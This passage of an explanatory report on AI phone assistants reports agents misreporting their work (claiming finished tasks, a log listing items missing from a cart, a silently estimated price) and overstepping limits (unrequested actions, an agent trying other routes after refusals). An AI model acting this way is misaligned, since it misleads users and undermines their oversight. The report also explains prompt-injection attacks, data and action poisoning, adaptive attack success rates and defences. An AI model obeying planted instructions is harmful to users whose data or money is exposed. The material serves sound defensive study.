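Others think the order leaves Google with too much power. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) points out that the five restricted features are almost exactly the ones a rival needs most, since they let an assistant understand what the user is doing and act on it. Google helps write the tests and approves the outside certifiers. Some conditions, such as "advanced reasoning capabilities", are vague, and regulators would find it hard to tell an honest rejection from a self-serving one. The Commission's April draft had no such certification scheme, so the final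 order is somewhat more favourable to Google.

In its submission to the Commission, Apple (2026) argued that the draft measures for Android would create "unjustifiable privacy and security risks". According to HotHardware's *EU Orders Google To Open Android To ChatGPT And Other AI Rivals*, Apple faces the same kind of demand and has chosen not to release Siri AI in the EU rather than open it to rivals on the Commission's terms. European iPhone owners therefore have one fewer assistant, at least for now, although the rule was meant to widen the choice of assistants.

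The result should be easier to see on Android from August 2027. Someone in Lyon could then ask ChatGPT to send their mother the brightened photo through a messaging app whose developer has never dealt with OpenAI. The developer could hide the list of chats from ChatGPT, which might then be unable to find the mother's chat.

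## How often assistants do the wrong thing, by mistake or through planted instructions

Approvals, spending limits and app vetoes all inconvenience the user, by interrupting them, blocking an order or leaving them a task to finish by hand. Whether they are worth the trouble depends partly on how often assistants do the wrong thing. Most errors are ordinary mistakes, such as tapping the wrong button, but an assistant can also follow instructions that someone has planted in a message or web page it reads.

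Google publishes a list of ordinary mistakes that Gemini might make while it controls the screen of an Android phone. It might misread an instruction, tap the wrong item, put the wrong quantity in a cart, forget something or order without permission. It might also report that it has finished a task when it hasn't. This mistake is hard to catch, because someone who believes an airport taxi is on its way has no reason to check until it fails to turn up.

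The list doesn't cover how often any of this happens. Researchers measure that with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that they give to different AI models and score the same way.

### Scores on phone tasks

AndroidWorld, the best-known early benchmark for phones, has 116 tasks. The best agent completed about 31% of them when the benchmark came out in 2024. Software could check the results by looking at the apps' stored data. Commercial shopping and delivery apps don't allow that, so benchmarks that use them need another way to judge success.

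Alibaba's *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) gives results from July for two newer benchmarks, MobileWorld and MobileWorld-Real. Two months earlier, Sui, Huang and colleagues tested twelve models on everyday tasks in commercial apps (*AndroidDaily*, 2026).

| | MobileWorld | MobileWorld-Real | AndroidDaily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 117 long tasks on a simulated phone, including tasks across several apps | 409 tasks in 104 apps on real phones | 350 tasks in 94 apps on real phones |
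| How success is checked | Software inspects the apps' data | Five AI judges review every action and vote | An AI judge compares every action with written guidelines |
| Unwanted side effects | The software can miss a change it wasn't written to look for | The judges can see them | Forbidden actions count as failure |
| Best score | 82.1% | 92.2% | 62.0% in the original tests |

Alibaba's own model scored highest on both the long simulated tasks and the tasks on real phones. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol completed 70.1% of the simulated tasks and 85.4% of those on real phones, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 completed 67.5% and 84.7%. So two of the leading general models failed about three in ten of the simulated tasks and about one in seven of the tasks on real phones.

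Even the higher figures probably overstate slightly how well the agents perform. MobileWorld-Real leaves out runs that failed because of an expired login or a lost connection. That is fair when comparing models, but these failures still leave the user's task undone. To keep the tasks repeatable, Alibaba also avoided any that depend on a past order, the contents of a cart or a particular bank card, which are some of the tasks where a mistake would do the most harm.

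*AndroidDaily* is stricter about side effects. Each task lists actions the agent must not take, such as paying for an order the user only wanted to preview, and a run fails if the agent takes one. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, completed 62.7% of tasks that needed at most one app and 59.5% of those that needed two or more. The larger Gemini 3 Pro dropped much more, from 63.0% to 41.9%, partly because it took 30 seconds per step and often ran out of time under the 40-minute limit.

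The AI judge was also too lenient. Sui and colleagues had people review 879 runs, and the judge agreed with them 87% of the time. But people found that 86 of the 274 runs the judge passed had failed, usually because of a small detail such as a wrong item.

Alibaba also tested its agent on *AndroidDaily* and reported 97.5%, with four rival models above 92%. Sui and colleagues reported 21.6% for one version of an open model called GUI-Owl-1.5-32B, while Alibaba reported 60.9% for another version. Two versions of one model are unlikely to differ that much, so most of the gap probably comes from how the two teams ran or judged the tests. Alibaba's higher scores therefore shouldn't be read as two months of progress.

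Results were less encouraging in a later benchmark, *APPSim-Bench* (September 2026), where the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 50.27%. The leading models completed about 60% of the tasks in Chinese apps but only about 40% in English ones, and just 0.36% of the tasks were solved by every model. *Same Tasks, Different Apps* (2026) examines whether an agent that can do a job in one app can still do it in another app of the same kind. A good score on one set of apps may therefore be a poor predictor of how well an agent will handle the apps on a particular person's phone.

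These scores don't measure how often assistants cause harm, because most benchmarks count an agent that runs out of time the same as one that sends a message to the wrong person. Users would most like to know how often an assistant does something unwanted that it can't undo. The failure rate is only a rough upper limit on that, and the true figure could be higher if the judge overlooks side effects.

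### What reviewers found in released products

Benchmarks mostly test models in research software. Reviewers have tried the products themselves, with fewer tasks and looser scoring.

The technology writer David Pogue gave the released Siri AI 125 requests and concluded in *A Day in the Life of Siri AI* (2026) that it is far better than people expect. Six Colors' *David Pogue tests Siri AI* (2026) agrees and mentions "a few failures", particularly where Siri needed connections to more apps, such as Health. A few failures in 125 requests would be a good record, but most of the requests in the day's log he published afterwards were for information, such as a flight time or a hotel membership number, where a wrong answer does limited damage.

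The log still contains some errors. Siri couldn't find a photo of Pogue with Tim Cook. When he asked for the nearest food of any kind, it sent him to a vending machine inside a locked federal building, which was correct according to the map but useless to him. The log also includes half of this report's running example. At a restaurant, with a new photo on the screen, Pogue said "Send this to Nicki" and Siri sent it to Nicki, his wife.

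Siri AI also did well on a task that crossed several apps, the last of five tests in TechRadar's *Siri AI vs ChatGPT*. According to Focus.ua's summary, *Siri AI на iPhone перевірили у п"яти тестах*, Siri correctly found the tickets for the TechRadar writer's next concert, added the date to the calendar and set a reminder for the evening before. In an earlier test, it had failed to find some tickets in the inbox until the writer named the venue.

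Other users had more trouble. In *Siri Successes and Failures*, the podcaster podfeet (2026) was pleased when Siri found a record of an old donation within seconds, but calls Siri "very hit or miss" on long walks. BGR's *4 Of The Biggest Problems I Have With Siri AI* describes requests that Siri didn't respond to. Siri also told the writer that a film wasn't playing, though a cinema ten minutes' drive away was showing it. According to Tom's Guide's *Apple’s Siri AI still lags behind Gemini and Alexa+ on Apple HomeView*, Siri could find restaurants and draft a message listing their addresses, but when a colleague asked Apple's new home display to order a pizza, Siri offered to phone the restaurant.

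Background agents take on more ambitious jobs. In a New York Times test, republished by The Indian Express, a reporter gave Meta's Muse and OpenAI's dots five tasks over two weeks:

| Task | Muse | dots |
|---|---|---|
| Book a table at a restaurant with 12 seats | Failed repeatedly | Reached the confirmation screen after repeated failures |
| Send a workout plan on arrival at the gym | Did it | Declined, because it can't act on the user's location |
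| Answer job adverts for a former nanny | Answered eight | Failed because of browser glitches |
| Suggest meals every morning | Did it | Did it |
| Get a tyre shop to match a lower price | Did it | Did it |

On a rough count, Muse completed four of the five jobs and dots completed three. Nearly all the failures were jobs left undone. But Muse answered the eight adverts while the reporter was loading groceries into a car, so the reporter wasn't watching each message go out. The reporter had written the text in advance, which left Muse less room for error. Two families replied within an hour.

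These reviews can show what a product is able to do, but not how often it goes wrong, because the reviewers chose the tasks and tried most of them only a few times. An error that happens once in fifty orders would probably not turn up in a review, though someone who orders every week would encounter it about once a year.

### How small errors add up

As the earlier seven-step example showed, small errors build up over a task. If each step has a 98% chance of being right, and the steps are independent, a 15-step task has a 0.98¹⁵, or about 74%, chance of going entirely right. At 99% per step, the chance is about 86%. In one of Alibaba's demonstrations, the agent took 27 steps across three apps to look up an address, find a popular café nearby and summarise what people had posted about it. At 98% per step, a task of that length would succeed about 58% of the time.

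An assistant can often recover from a wrong step, for example by going back after it opens the wrong page. If it gets each step right 98% of the time and any unrepaired error ruins the task, it completes a 15-step task 74% of the time when it repairs no errors. If it notices and repairs half its errors, each step comes out right 99% of the time and the task succeeds 86% of the time. If it repairs four errors in five, the task succeeds about 94% of the time.

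Sui and colleagues found that this ability accounts for much of the difference between models. On real phones, pages load slowly and pop-ups appear without warning. When this happened, the strongest general-purpose models usually made a new plan or backed out. Models trained specially to operate screens were more likely to continue with a wrong approach, or to repeat the same actions until they ran out of steps.

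One reported error shows why agents can't always recover from their mistakes. An agent looked at a list of cinemas and chose the right one. Before its tap landed, a new item appeared and pushed the list down, so the tap hit something else. The agent needed a few extra steps to get back. If the tap had hit a "Send" or "Pay" button, the agent might not have been able to undo the action.

An assistant also has to fix any earlier mistakes before it takes an irreversible step. While it is preparing the photo for Mum, it can still fix the brightness, swap the picture or correct the contact. Once it sends the message, it can no longer fix mistakes it missed, or any error in the sending itself. If the assistant repairs four in five errors at every step of the same 15-step task except sending, it succeeds about 93% of the time. That is barely less than before, but sending now causes more than a quarter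 of the remaining failures.

Real steps aren't independent, so errors tend to cluster. An agent that misreads one screen of an unfamiliar app will probably misread the next. The large differences between apps in *APPSim-Bench* are consistent with this. An assistant may therefore be dependable in the three apps a person uses most and poor in a fourth, which its average score would not show.

### How planted instructions mislead an assistant

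The errors described so far are accidents, but in prompt injection someone other than the user tries to cause them by planting instructions in content the assistant reads. This works because a language model receives the user's request and that content as the same kind of text, and can't reliably distinguish instructions from other text. Google notes that the planted text may be visible to the assistant but hidden from the user.

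Apple distinguishes two effects of planted instructions, which it calls data poisoning and action poisoning. In data poisoning, the assistant takes the action the user wanted, but the attacker has altered its details. For example, the user asks to send a message to Mum, and the message goes to the attacker. In action poisoning, the attacker changes which action the assistant takes. For example, the user asks for a summary of an email, and the assistant sends the email's contents to a website instead.

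Google's examples fall into the same two groups. Changing the delivery address alters the details of an order the user wanted, and placing an order the user never asked for is a different action. Altered details are probably harder to spot, because someone who asks the assistant to send a photo expects to see that it sent one and may not check further.

The harm an attack can do depends on what the assistant can access. The software developer Simon Willison warns that private data, content from untrusted sources, and a way to send information out are especially dangerous together. Apple repeats his warning to developers and widens the third item to any action with a side effect, since deleting a photo can hurt the user without anything leaving the phone.

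Each part is fairly harmless without the others. An assistant that reads a malicious web page but has no private data has nothing to leak. One that has private data but reads only what its user wrote can't receive instructions from anyone else. One that has private data and reads a malicious page, but can only display an answer on the screen, may mislead the user but can't send the data anywhere itself.

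A useful phone assistant tends to have access to private data, exposure to text from strangers, and the ability to send things. When it sends the brightened photo by controlling the screen, it sees private chats, and some of that text may come from strangers. Declared actions expose it to much less of this, although the model may still have to read messages for other requests.

When Apple delayed its more personal Siri in March 2025, Willison guessed that security might be the reason. He thought that reading information in apps and then acting on it was the worst possible combination for prompt injection. MacRumors reports that the architecture was inadequate, but Willison could also be right.

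### How often planted instructions work

Researchers test how often planted instructions work by placing them in content an agent will read during an ordinary task. The attack success rate is the share of tasks in which the agent does what the attacker wanted.

In *GhostEI-Bench* (October 2025), fraud attacks and disinformation attacks each succeeded more than 45% of the time against several phone agents. Agents did worst in social media and everyday service apps, presumably because those apps combine content from strangers with buttons that trigger actions. Misleading content worked better when it appeared during the task than when it was there from the start.

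Ten months later, *MobileWorldSafety* (2026) reported rates that were no better, between 40.4% and 66.9%. Every leading general-purpose model it tested was more likely to carry out the planted instruction than to finish the user's task safely. The two benchmarks use different tasks and attacks, so they don't show a trend, but they give no sign that the problem was going away.

Some smaller models trained specially to operate screens looked safer, but often only because they broke down before reaching the planted text. When they did reach it, the attacks succeeded about as often as against the better general models, in 40.4% of cases for one and 44.3% for another. A more capable assistant can therefore be more exposed, because it gets far enough into the task to read the attacker's text.

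Some reported rates are much lower, but they can understate the risk from attackers who adapt. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven agents that work in web browsers, not phone apps, on 1,024 tasks. With a fixed set of planted instructions, the attacks succeeded in 0.5% to 4% of the tasks. When the attack could adapt to each agent's responses, with up to 64 attempts per task, the rates rose to 31% for Anthropic's Sonnet 5, 65% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and between 79% and 95% for the other five.

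An attacker who gets only one attempt on a user's phone would succeed less often than one who gets 64. But attackers can often practise on their own copy of a product first, so the fixed test overstates how safe agents are, because an agent can pass it by resisting older attacks.

*BrowseSafe++* found that the attack success rate fell to 7.9% for Sonnet 5 and 28.5% for GPT-5.5 when the attacker had to make the agent change something in an app, not just give a false answer. For the other five models, it stayed between 59% and 91%. At least some models seem to be more careful about actions than about answers, which is the right priority for a phone assistant.

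All these rates apply once an attack is on the screen. They don't measure how often ordinary users encounter one, which may be rare now. But an assistant that reads every incoming email for a year gives attackers far more opportunities than one that only orders dinner once a week.

### Which defences are fixed, and which only lower the odds

Some defences, which Apple calls deterministic, are fixed rules that ordinary software enforces, so they work regardless of what the model has read. Others, which Apple calls probabilistic, are meant to make the model behave better, and usually do.

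Developers who build their own agents with Apple's tools can add a check that runs each time the model chooses an action, before the action runs. If the check returns an error, the action doesn't run. In Apple's example, a tea-ordering app uses the check to require the user's confirmation for anything that costs money. Because a single check covers every action, the developer doesn't have to remember to protect each one.

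Another fixed rule removes private details from text before it reaches the model, so the model can't leak them. However, the rule misses any details that the software doesn't recognise as private. It also doesn't suit tasks that require those details, such as filling in an address on a delivery form.

Fixed rules are better at stopping a changed action than changes to the details of an allowed one. If a rule blocks deletion, it does so however the attacker phrases the request. But a rule that allows messages will also allow one to the wrong person, unless it restricts the recipients, for example to the chat that is already open.

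The main probabilistic defence in Apple's talk is spotlighting. The software puts markers around outside text, such as posts on a public feed, to flag it to the model as untrusted. Apple recommends spotlighting but warns that an attacker may be able to write text that cancels its effect. In Apple's tools, the markers last for only one pass of the agent's loop, so the software has to add them again on each pass.

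It is harder to tell from the outside whether Google's safeguards are fixed rules or rely on a model's judgement. Google says Gemini should recognise and refuse harmful requests, and should stay within the apps and actions a task needs. Refusing harmful requests presumably relies on a model's judgement. The limit on apps and actions could be a fixed rule if Android itself keeps Gemini out of other apps, but Google's cautious wording doesn't make clear whether it does.

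Several defences together work better than any one of them. *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) tested this on AI agents in general. Without any defence, 73.2% of the attacks succeeded. A filter that screens incoming content cut this to 41.0%, clearer boundaries between instructions and other text to 23.4%, and the complete set of defences to 8.7%.

That is a large improvement, but errors add up over repeated attacks, as they do over a long task. If each attack has an independent 8.7% chance of success, an assistant that meets ten of them has about a 60% chance of falling for at least one. The attacks that still got through were mostly the more sophisticated ones, so a determined attacker would probably succeed more than 8.7% of the time.

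Neither Apple nor Google claims to have solved the problem. Apple told developers in June 2026 that preventing these attacks is still "an active research area", and that for now the best they can do is work out how exposed their app is and reduce the risk. Google says its safeguards for screen control don't guarantee protection against every risk. It advises people not to use the feature in emergencies or for tasks that involve sensitive information, and to give Gemini only tasks they are comfortable with. But the same page suggests asking Gemini to order groceries to Mum's house, which would require her address.

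## Whether users catch mistakes when they watch or approve

When an assistant makes a mistake and no fixed rule stops it, the user is the last check before a message or payment goes out. Google ranks monitoring above its own safeguards for screen control, and tells people to be "extra watchful" when a task is important or a mistake could be a problem. This advice assumes that people who watch an assistant will notice its mistakes. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 tested this assumption by giving people agents that made mistakes. Nearly all the experiments used browsers, coding tools or simulations instead of phones, so they are only a rough guide to how well phone users would catch mistakes.

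### Approving a plan and approving each step

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports the largest experiment, with 248 people recruited online. Each person worked through six simulated everyday tasks, such as exchanging currency, paying off a credit card and changing an alarm. The assistant, which ran on the older model GPT-3.5, first wrote a plan and then carried it out one action at a time. Three of the six plans had a flaw. One group could edit the plan, another could approve or correct each action, a third could do both, and a fourth had to accept whatever the assistant did.

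Most people trusted the plans, whether sound or flawed. In the two groups that couldn't edit the plans, only 3% to 21% of people said they distrusted a flawed one, depending on the task and the group. The same groups trusted the sound plans 81% to 97% of the time.

Editing the plan helped little and sometimes made results worse. In the currency task, the plan put two transactions into one step, but the assistant could perform only one action per step, so it always missed one. Of the people who could edit the plan, 10% to 13% got the right result. The tutorial had explained this fairly technical flaw, but an ordinary user could reasonably miss it. The alarm task is more worrying because its plan was already correct. The assistant got the alarms right for 95% of the people who left everything to it, and for only 75% of those who could edit the plan but not the actions.

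Approving individual actions worked better in one task, planning a trip to Japan. The plan was sound, but the assistant often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. It succeeded for 6% of the people who left everything to it and for 22% to 23% of those who reviewed each action. Seeing the actual itinerary evidently helped, but more than three quarters of the reviewers still got a wrong result. Across all six tasks, people with both kinds of control got 56% right and people with neither got 54%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Those with both also reported a heavier workload and less confidence.

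A 2026 model would make fewer of these mistakes, but its plans would probably be more convincing, so there is little reason to expect people to spot a larger share of the mistakes that remain.

### Watching the assistant work

Gemini's "View progress" button lets users watch a task live. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of watching in a browser, on pages with dark patterns. These are designs that push people into choices they wouldn't otherwise make. In one example, an agent subscribing to a content creator also agreed to personalised advertising because it treated the tick box as compulsory.

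People watching the agent could take over and then hand the task back. The agent avoided more dark patterns with a person watching than it did alone. But watching was tiring, and people sometimes concentrated so hard on one part of the screen that they missed a dark pattern in another. People can also fall for dark patterns themselves. Someone who always accepts the default settings on a website is unlikely to object when an agent does the same.

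Few people will give an assistant their full attention. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 employees of a large technology company supervised three browser tasks at once, which is closer to how people would use a background assistant. They could edit the agent's plan, watch its browser, read its log and take over.

Adding a Hawaiian pizza to a cart went wrong in one of nine attempts. Collecting tuna recipes from a website went wrong in five of ten, and working out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes went wrong in ten of twelve. In six of the aquarium runs, the agent couldn't find the child's ticket price and estimated it. Three participants noticed the estimate, but none of them found the right answer.

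The one failed pizza order is closest to a phone task. The participant had added garlic puffs and fries. The log listed three items in the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart contained only two. A glance at the cart would have revealed the mistake, so people need to watch the app itself and not just the log.

### Checking finished work

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then tested three summary designs on 12 people to see whether a better summary would help users who come back after the agent has finished. Participants recognised 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a text that linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of requirements and assumptions. Each design came with different tasks, so the designs may not explain much of the difference. Several participants said they accepted a wrong answer because the agent's steps looked reasonable,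 even though one of those steps had gone wrong.

The team built the list of requirements and assumptions into a new display and compared it with the original, using 12 new participants. People who correctly identified a wrong answer took about 230 seconds with the new display, compared with 271 seconds with the original. Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, but the published averages imply that participants missed 11 of 24 wrong answers with each display. The whole gain came from participants rejecting two fewer correct answers with the new display.

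When people accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident in it with the new display, rating their confidence 4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6 with the old one. The sample is small, but the result suggests that tidier summaries, such as a row of green ticks, may reassure people without helping them catch mistakes.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) also reports misplaced confidence, in an experiment where 36 people used an agent to write short programs. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks didn't catch, and the instructions had warned that passing the checks didn't prove the code correct. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects (39%). For 34 of the 43 they missed, they rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5.

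Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though some of the extra time presumably went on the repair rather than on careful checking. Beginners fixed 17% of the defects and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference, which suggests that delegating a lot doesn't by itself make people good supervisors.

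Checking a grocery order takes less expertise than checking code, so phone users may be better at catching mistakes. But phone tasks can have hidden mistakes too, such as a photo sent to the wrong "Mum".

People may stay careful only briefly after a visible failure. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task whose checks had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 cases come from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. The pattern fits what people said in interviews before the experiment. One said a made-up citation "snapped me out of it", and another scrolled through YouTube while the agent worked.

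### What repeated prompts do to people

A confirmation prompt at least reaches people who aren't watching. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested prompts on 113 people without software backgrounds. They supervised an assistant through a simulated day in which it attempted 18 actions, seven of them beyond what the user had asked for. The assistant asked one group to approve every action. For a second group, an AI model reviewed the actions. A third group set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

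The rule-setters did worst, letting through 148 unrequested actions, or about 60% of those they faced. Going by the published differences between the groups, people who approved every action let through about 40%, and the AI reviewer about 46%. The rule-setters had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put most of the decisions off until later, and they approved 133 of the 148 actions themselves when prompted.

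This result doesn't fit well with the usual complaint that too many prompts make people careless. The rule-setters saw about 11 prompts each, compared with 18 for the people asked to approve every action, but they still blocked less. They may have felt that their rules were protecting them, although the experiment can't separate that from other differences between the designs. The result is also a problem for preset limits, since a rule set to "ask" doesn't set a limit.

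Habituation, in which people respond less to something the more often they see it, is an older concern. Phone owners have already seen many permission requests. Android apps used to list the permissions they wanted during installation, and since 2015 they have asked for sensitive ones, such as location, during use. According to Yan's review of earlier research, people overlook or misunderstand permissions, and repeated privacy notices become a substantial burden. An assistant's confirmation appears on the same screen and requires the same tap, but showing the actual photo and recipient gives people more to look at than another request for their location.

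The clearest recent evidence of habituation comes from coding. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that people reviewing code written by agents approved more of it over time while writing 28% fewer comments. It interpreted this as a sign of reduced effort, because the reviewers whose approvals rose most also tended to cut their comments most. That is plausible, but the agents may also have earned the reviewers' trust, and better code would give reviewers less to comment on.

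People may keep pressing "approve" for reasons other than trust. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, attributes repeated approvals partly to habit, tiredness and pressure to finish. Refusing can also be hard. One interviewee turned down several requests, but the agent kept trying other routes, and the interviewee could no longer tell whether it was staying within the limit.

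Many coding tools now let people skip approval prompts. The makers of Claude Code, a coding agent, introduced its Auto Mode partly to reduce approval fatigue, and other tools let users give approval for a whole session. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) shows what can go wrong. Of 290 reports about agents and users' files, 80 involved automatic approval and 31 involved prompts that didn't make the consequences clear, with some overlap. For instance, a prompt might show a short command that runs a script, but not what the script will do to the user's files.

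These figures count only problems, so they don't show what share of experienced users approve everything automatically, or how often doing so causes no harm. Programmers also have a stronger reason to approve automatically, because a single coding session can produce hundreds of prompts, while a grocery order might produce two. Prompts from daily scheduled tasks would add up, though.

### Asking only when there is a choice

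*Morae*, the agent that tries to pause only when the user has a real choice to make, grew out of a week-long field study in which four blind or low-vision people used an ordinary browser agent for everyday tasks. The browser agent reported finishing 484 tasks but had finished only 189 of them correctly. In 182 of the others, the request had left something open, such as a travel date or which of several equally cheap drinks to buy, and the agent carried on anyway.

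In follow-up interviews about a sample of the tasks, participants said that in 95% of such situations they hadn't realised there were other options, so they couldn't have objected to the choice.

Even so, they worked about five times faster with the agent than with a screen reader alone, taking 42 seconds per task instead of 217. Peru (2026), in *AGI Is Showing What Hands-Free AI Can Actually Do on a Phone*, similarly expects voice-driven phone agents to help people with mobility or vision difficulties, as well as anyone driving or cooking. Her article is tagged "partner content", so it may be promotional, but the benefit is easy to believe.

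Many of these people can't use a purely visual progress view. OpenAI's browser agent Operator, which *Morae* used for comparison, showed its remote browser as a stream of pictures. A sighted person could see the wrong item go into the cart, but a screen reader had no text or button labels to read aloud, so a blind user had to trust that the agent had chosen correctly. Drivers can't safely watch the screen either. Someone with limited hand movement might see a wrong tap but be unable to reach "Stop task" in time.

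Google's instructions for watching Gemini don't mention screen readers. Since the app runs on the phone, Google could in principle pass the app's labels to a screen reader, which is harder to do with pictures from a remote machine.

*Morae* instead plays one sound when it clicks, another when it types, and a third when it needs an answer. It then lists the options in a form a screen reader can read. If the user asks, a second AI model can check the result. Ten blind or low-vision people compared *Morae* with Operator, and all ten preferred *Morae*. They completed more tasks with it (an average of 5.5, versus 3.9 with Operator) and made more choices that matched their preferences, but they took longer per task (129 seconds versus 87).

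The timing of *Morae*'s pauses is still far from reliable. In tests on 256 tasks, it paused at about 70% of the points where it should have, and about 40% of its pauses were wrong or unnecessary. Pausing at choices also doesn't stop it from making a mistake afterwards, such as tapping the wrong flavour once the user has picked one.

The experiments differ too much to rank the forms of oversight by their percentages. Some errors were obvious and others were hard to spot, and some participants knew far more about software than most phone owners do.

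| Form of oversight | Setting | Errors or choices that got attention |
|---|---|---|
| Approving a plan | Simulated everyday tasks (He and colleagues) | 3% to 21% of people distrusted flawed plans they couldn't edit |
| Approving every action | Simulated day (Yan) | About 60% of unrequested actions blocked |
| Watching live, with three tasks at once | Browser (Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues) | Three of six estimated prices noticed |
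| Reading a summary afterwards | Browser (Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues) | 13 of 24 wrong answers recognised, with either display |
| Checking finished work | Coding (Dissanayake and colleagues) | 28 of 71 hidden defects fixed |
| Being asked at real choices | Browser (*Morae*) | Agent paused at about 70% of the right points |

People did worst when they judged a plan, before there was any result to look at. When they could see a specific action or result, they caught about half of the errors in several of these studies, which is far fewer than most people would expect to catch.

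### How many errors get through in a year

The number of consequential errors that get past the user is the number of tasks, times the share of tasks that contain such an error, times the share of those errors the user misses. The figures below are invented to illustrate this.

Suppose a user delegates 200 tasks a year, the assistant makes a consequential error in 10% of them, and the user catches half of those errors. The assistant then makes 20 consequential errors a year, and the user misses 10. Halving either the error rate, to 5%, or the share of errors the user misses, to 25%, would reduce the missed errors to five a year. Doing both would reduce them to two or three.

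In this calculation, a better assistant and a more careful user reduce uncaught errors equally. In practice, the error rate and the share of errors users catch probably affect each other, because people check less when an assistant rarely fails. If the error rate halves but the user now catches only a quarter of the errors, 7.5 get through in an average year. If the user stops checking altogether, 10 get through, the same number as before the assistant improved.

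Giving up on checks can be reasonable. If each check takes 30 seconds, 200 checks a year take 100 minutes. At the original error rate they catch ten errors, or one for every ten minutes of checking. At half that rate they catch five, or one every 20 minutes. That is too long to spend catching an order for the wrong ice cream, but well worth it to catch a $900 payment to a stranger. So as assistants improve, there is less reason to check every task, but still fairly strong reason to check payments and messages.

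### What a study on real phones would need to measure

The few user studies on phones mostly didn't test whether users catch mistakes. In *DroidRetriever* (2025), 13 people compared several ways of finding information on a phone, using one task within a single app and one across apps, and then discussed trust and their sense of control when they took over. For *UIAnchor* (2026), researchers surveyed 71 smartphone users and showed 24 people live demonstrations of a phone agent. Of those 24, 58.3% said the way it handled pop-ups made it seem more intelligent. Users may check an assistant less carefully if it seems intelligent, and watching a demonstration is different from being responsible for what the agent does.

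A better study would run for weeks on people's own phones, with their own contacts and shopping, while they get on with other things. The researchers would need to plant errors, such as a wrong quantity, an old address or the wrong one of two similar photos, and intercept the last step so that nobody loses money or sends anything embarrassing. Participants would have to agree to this in advance, which would make them more alert at first, but that alertness would have time to wear off over the weeks.

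The errors would also have to be rare, because people who encounter one every few minutes learn to look for them. The study would therefore need many participants. If 200 people each delegated 100 tasks and one task in 50 contained a planted error, the study would yield 400 errors, or two per person.

For each error, the researchers should record whether the person noticed it, whether they noticed in time to reverse the action, how long they looked at the confirmation, and whether they opened the live view. They should also count false alarms, since a user who refuses every order would catch every mistake but also block every correct order. Different groups should get different forms of oversight, including one group with none, and the study should include enough people who use screen readers or voice control to show whether each form works for them.

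## Who bears the loss when an assistant pays wrongly

Some mistakes that users miss will cost money. Google tells people who use screen control on Android that they are responsible for what Gemini does during a task, "including mistakes and unexpected results like purchases".

A company's terms govern only its own dealings with the user. The bank that issued the card and the shop that took the order have separate obligations, and payment law gives customers some rights that they can't sign away. Someone whose assistant buys the wrong thing may get the money back from the shop or the bank, even if Google owes them nothing.

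### What the companies' terms say

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) make users responsible for transactions made by dots, its background agent. Users must also set suitable limits for it, supervise it as closely as the risks require, and monitor their accounts. If they find an error, they must promptly report it to their bank or payment provider, which may have had no part in the mistake.

The protections that both companies advertise also come from the card, and cardholders already had them. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), its new wallet for agents preserves existing card protections "for eligible disputes". Google says much the same about purchases through Gemini.

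Loyal Agents, a project on the duties that AI agents should owe their users, reviewed the consumer terms of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in April 2026. All four companies shifted risk to the user without accepting a duty of loyalty, and paying for a subscription made little difference. Google's general terms also capped its liability at the greater of $200 or a year's fees. Under those terms, someone who used Gemini for free and lost $900 could recover at most $200 from Google, even if Google was at fault.

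Apple and Meta had similar caps on liability before they released their current agents. Apple's iOS 18 licence limited its liability to $250, and Meta's general terms from January 2025 limited Meta's to the greater of $100 or a year's payments. ByteDance has less need of such a clause for purchases because its Doubao assistant leaves payment to the user, though Doubao could still put the wrong items in the basket.

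Courts may not enforce all of these terms. The US law on debit cards and bank transfers forbids agreements that waive a customer's rights under it, and under its official interpretation, carelessness doesn't increase a customer's liability. In the EU, unfair terms in a consumer contract don't bind the consumer. But these rules only preserve rights the customer already has, and in the US those rights often depend on whether the assistant had authority to pay.

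### Authority, and why software is not a legal agent

Agency law deals with people who act for others. The person who gives instructions is the principal, and the person who carries them out is the agent, a narrower meaning than the technology industry gives the word. An agent has actual authority when it reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants it to act. It has apparent authority when something the principal did leads someone else, such as a shop, to reasonably believe that the agent may act.

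Suppose a restaurant owner has sent her chef to the same fish supplier every week for years. One week she tells him to spend no more than $500, and he spends $700. He had no actual authority to spend the extra $200, but he had apparent authority because the supplier didn't know about the limit. The owner owes the supplier the full $700 and can then claim the $200 from the chef.

That last step doesn't work with software, which has no money and can't be sued. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential 2006 summary of American agency law, limits agents to people and organisations and treats a computer program as a tool of the person who uses it. A court may therefore regard an assistant's purchase as the user's own, much as the judges in Amazon's case against Perplexity regarded the users as the ones accessing Amazon's site.

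A company can be a legal agent, so a user could argue that Google or OpenAI was acting as their agent. Agents owe loyalty and care to the people they act for, and may have to compensate them for ignoring instructions. Loyal Agents found no clause in the four sets of consumer terms that expressly rules out such a relationship, but OpenAI's business terms do rule it out. The argument might still fail, because offering someone a program isn't obviously the same as agreeing to act for them.

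### US rules for debit and credit cards

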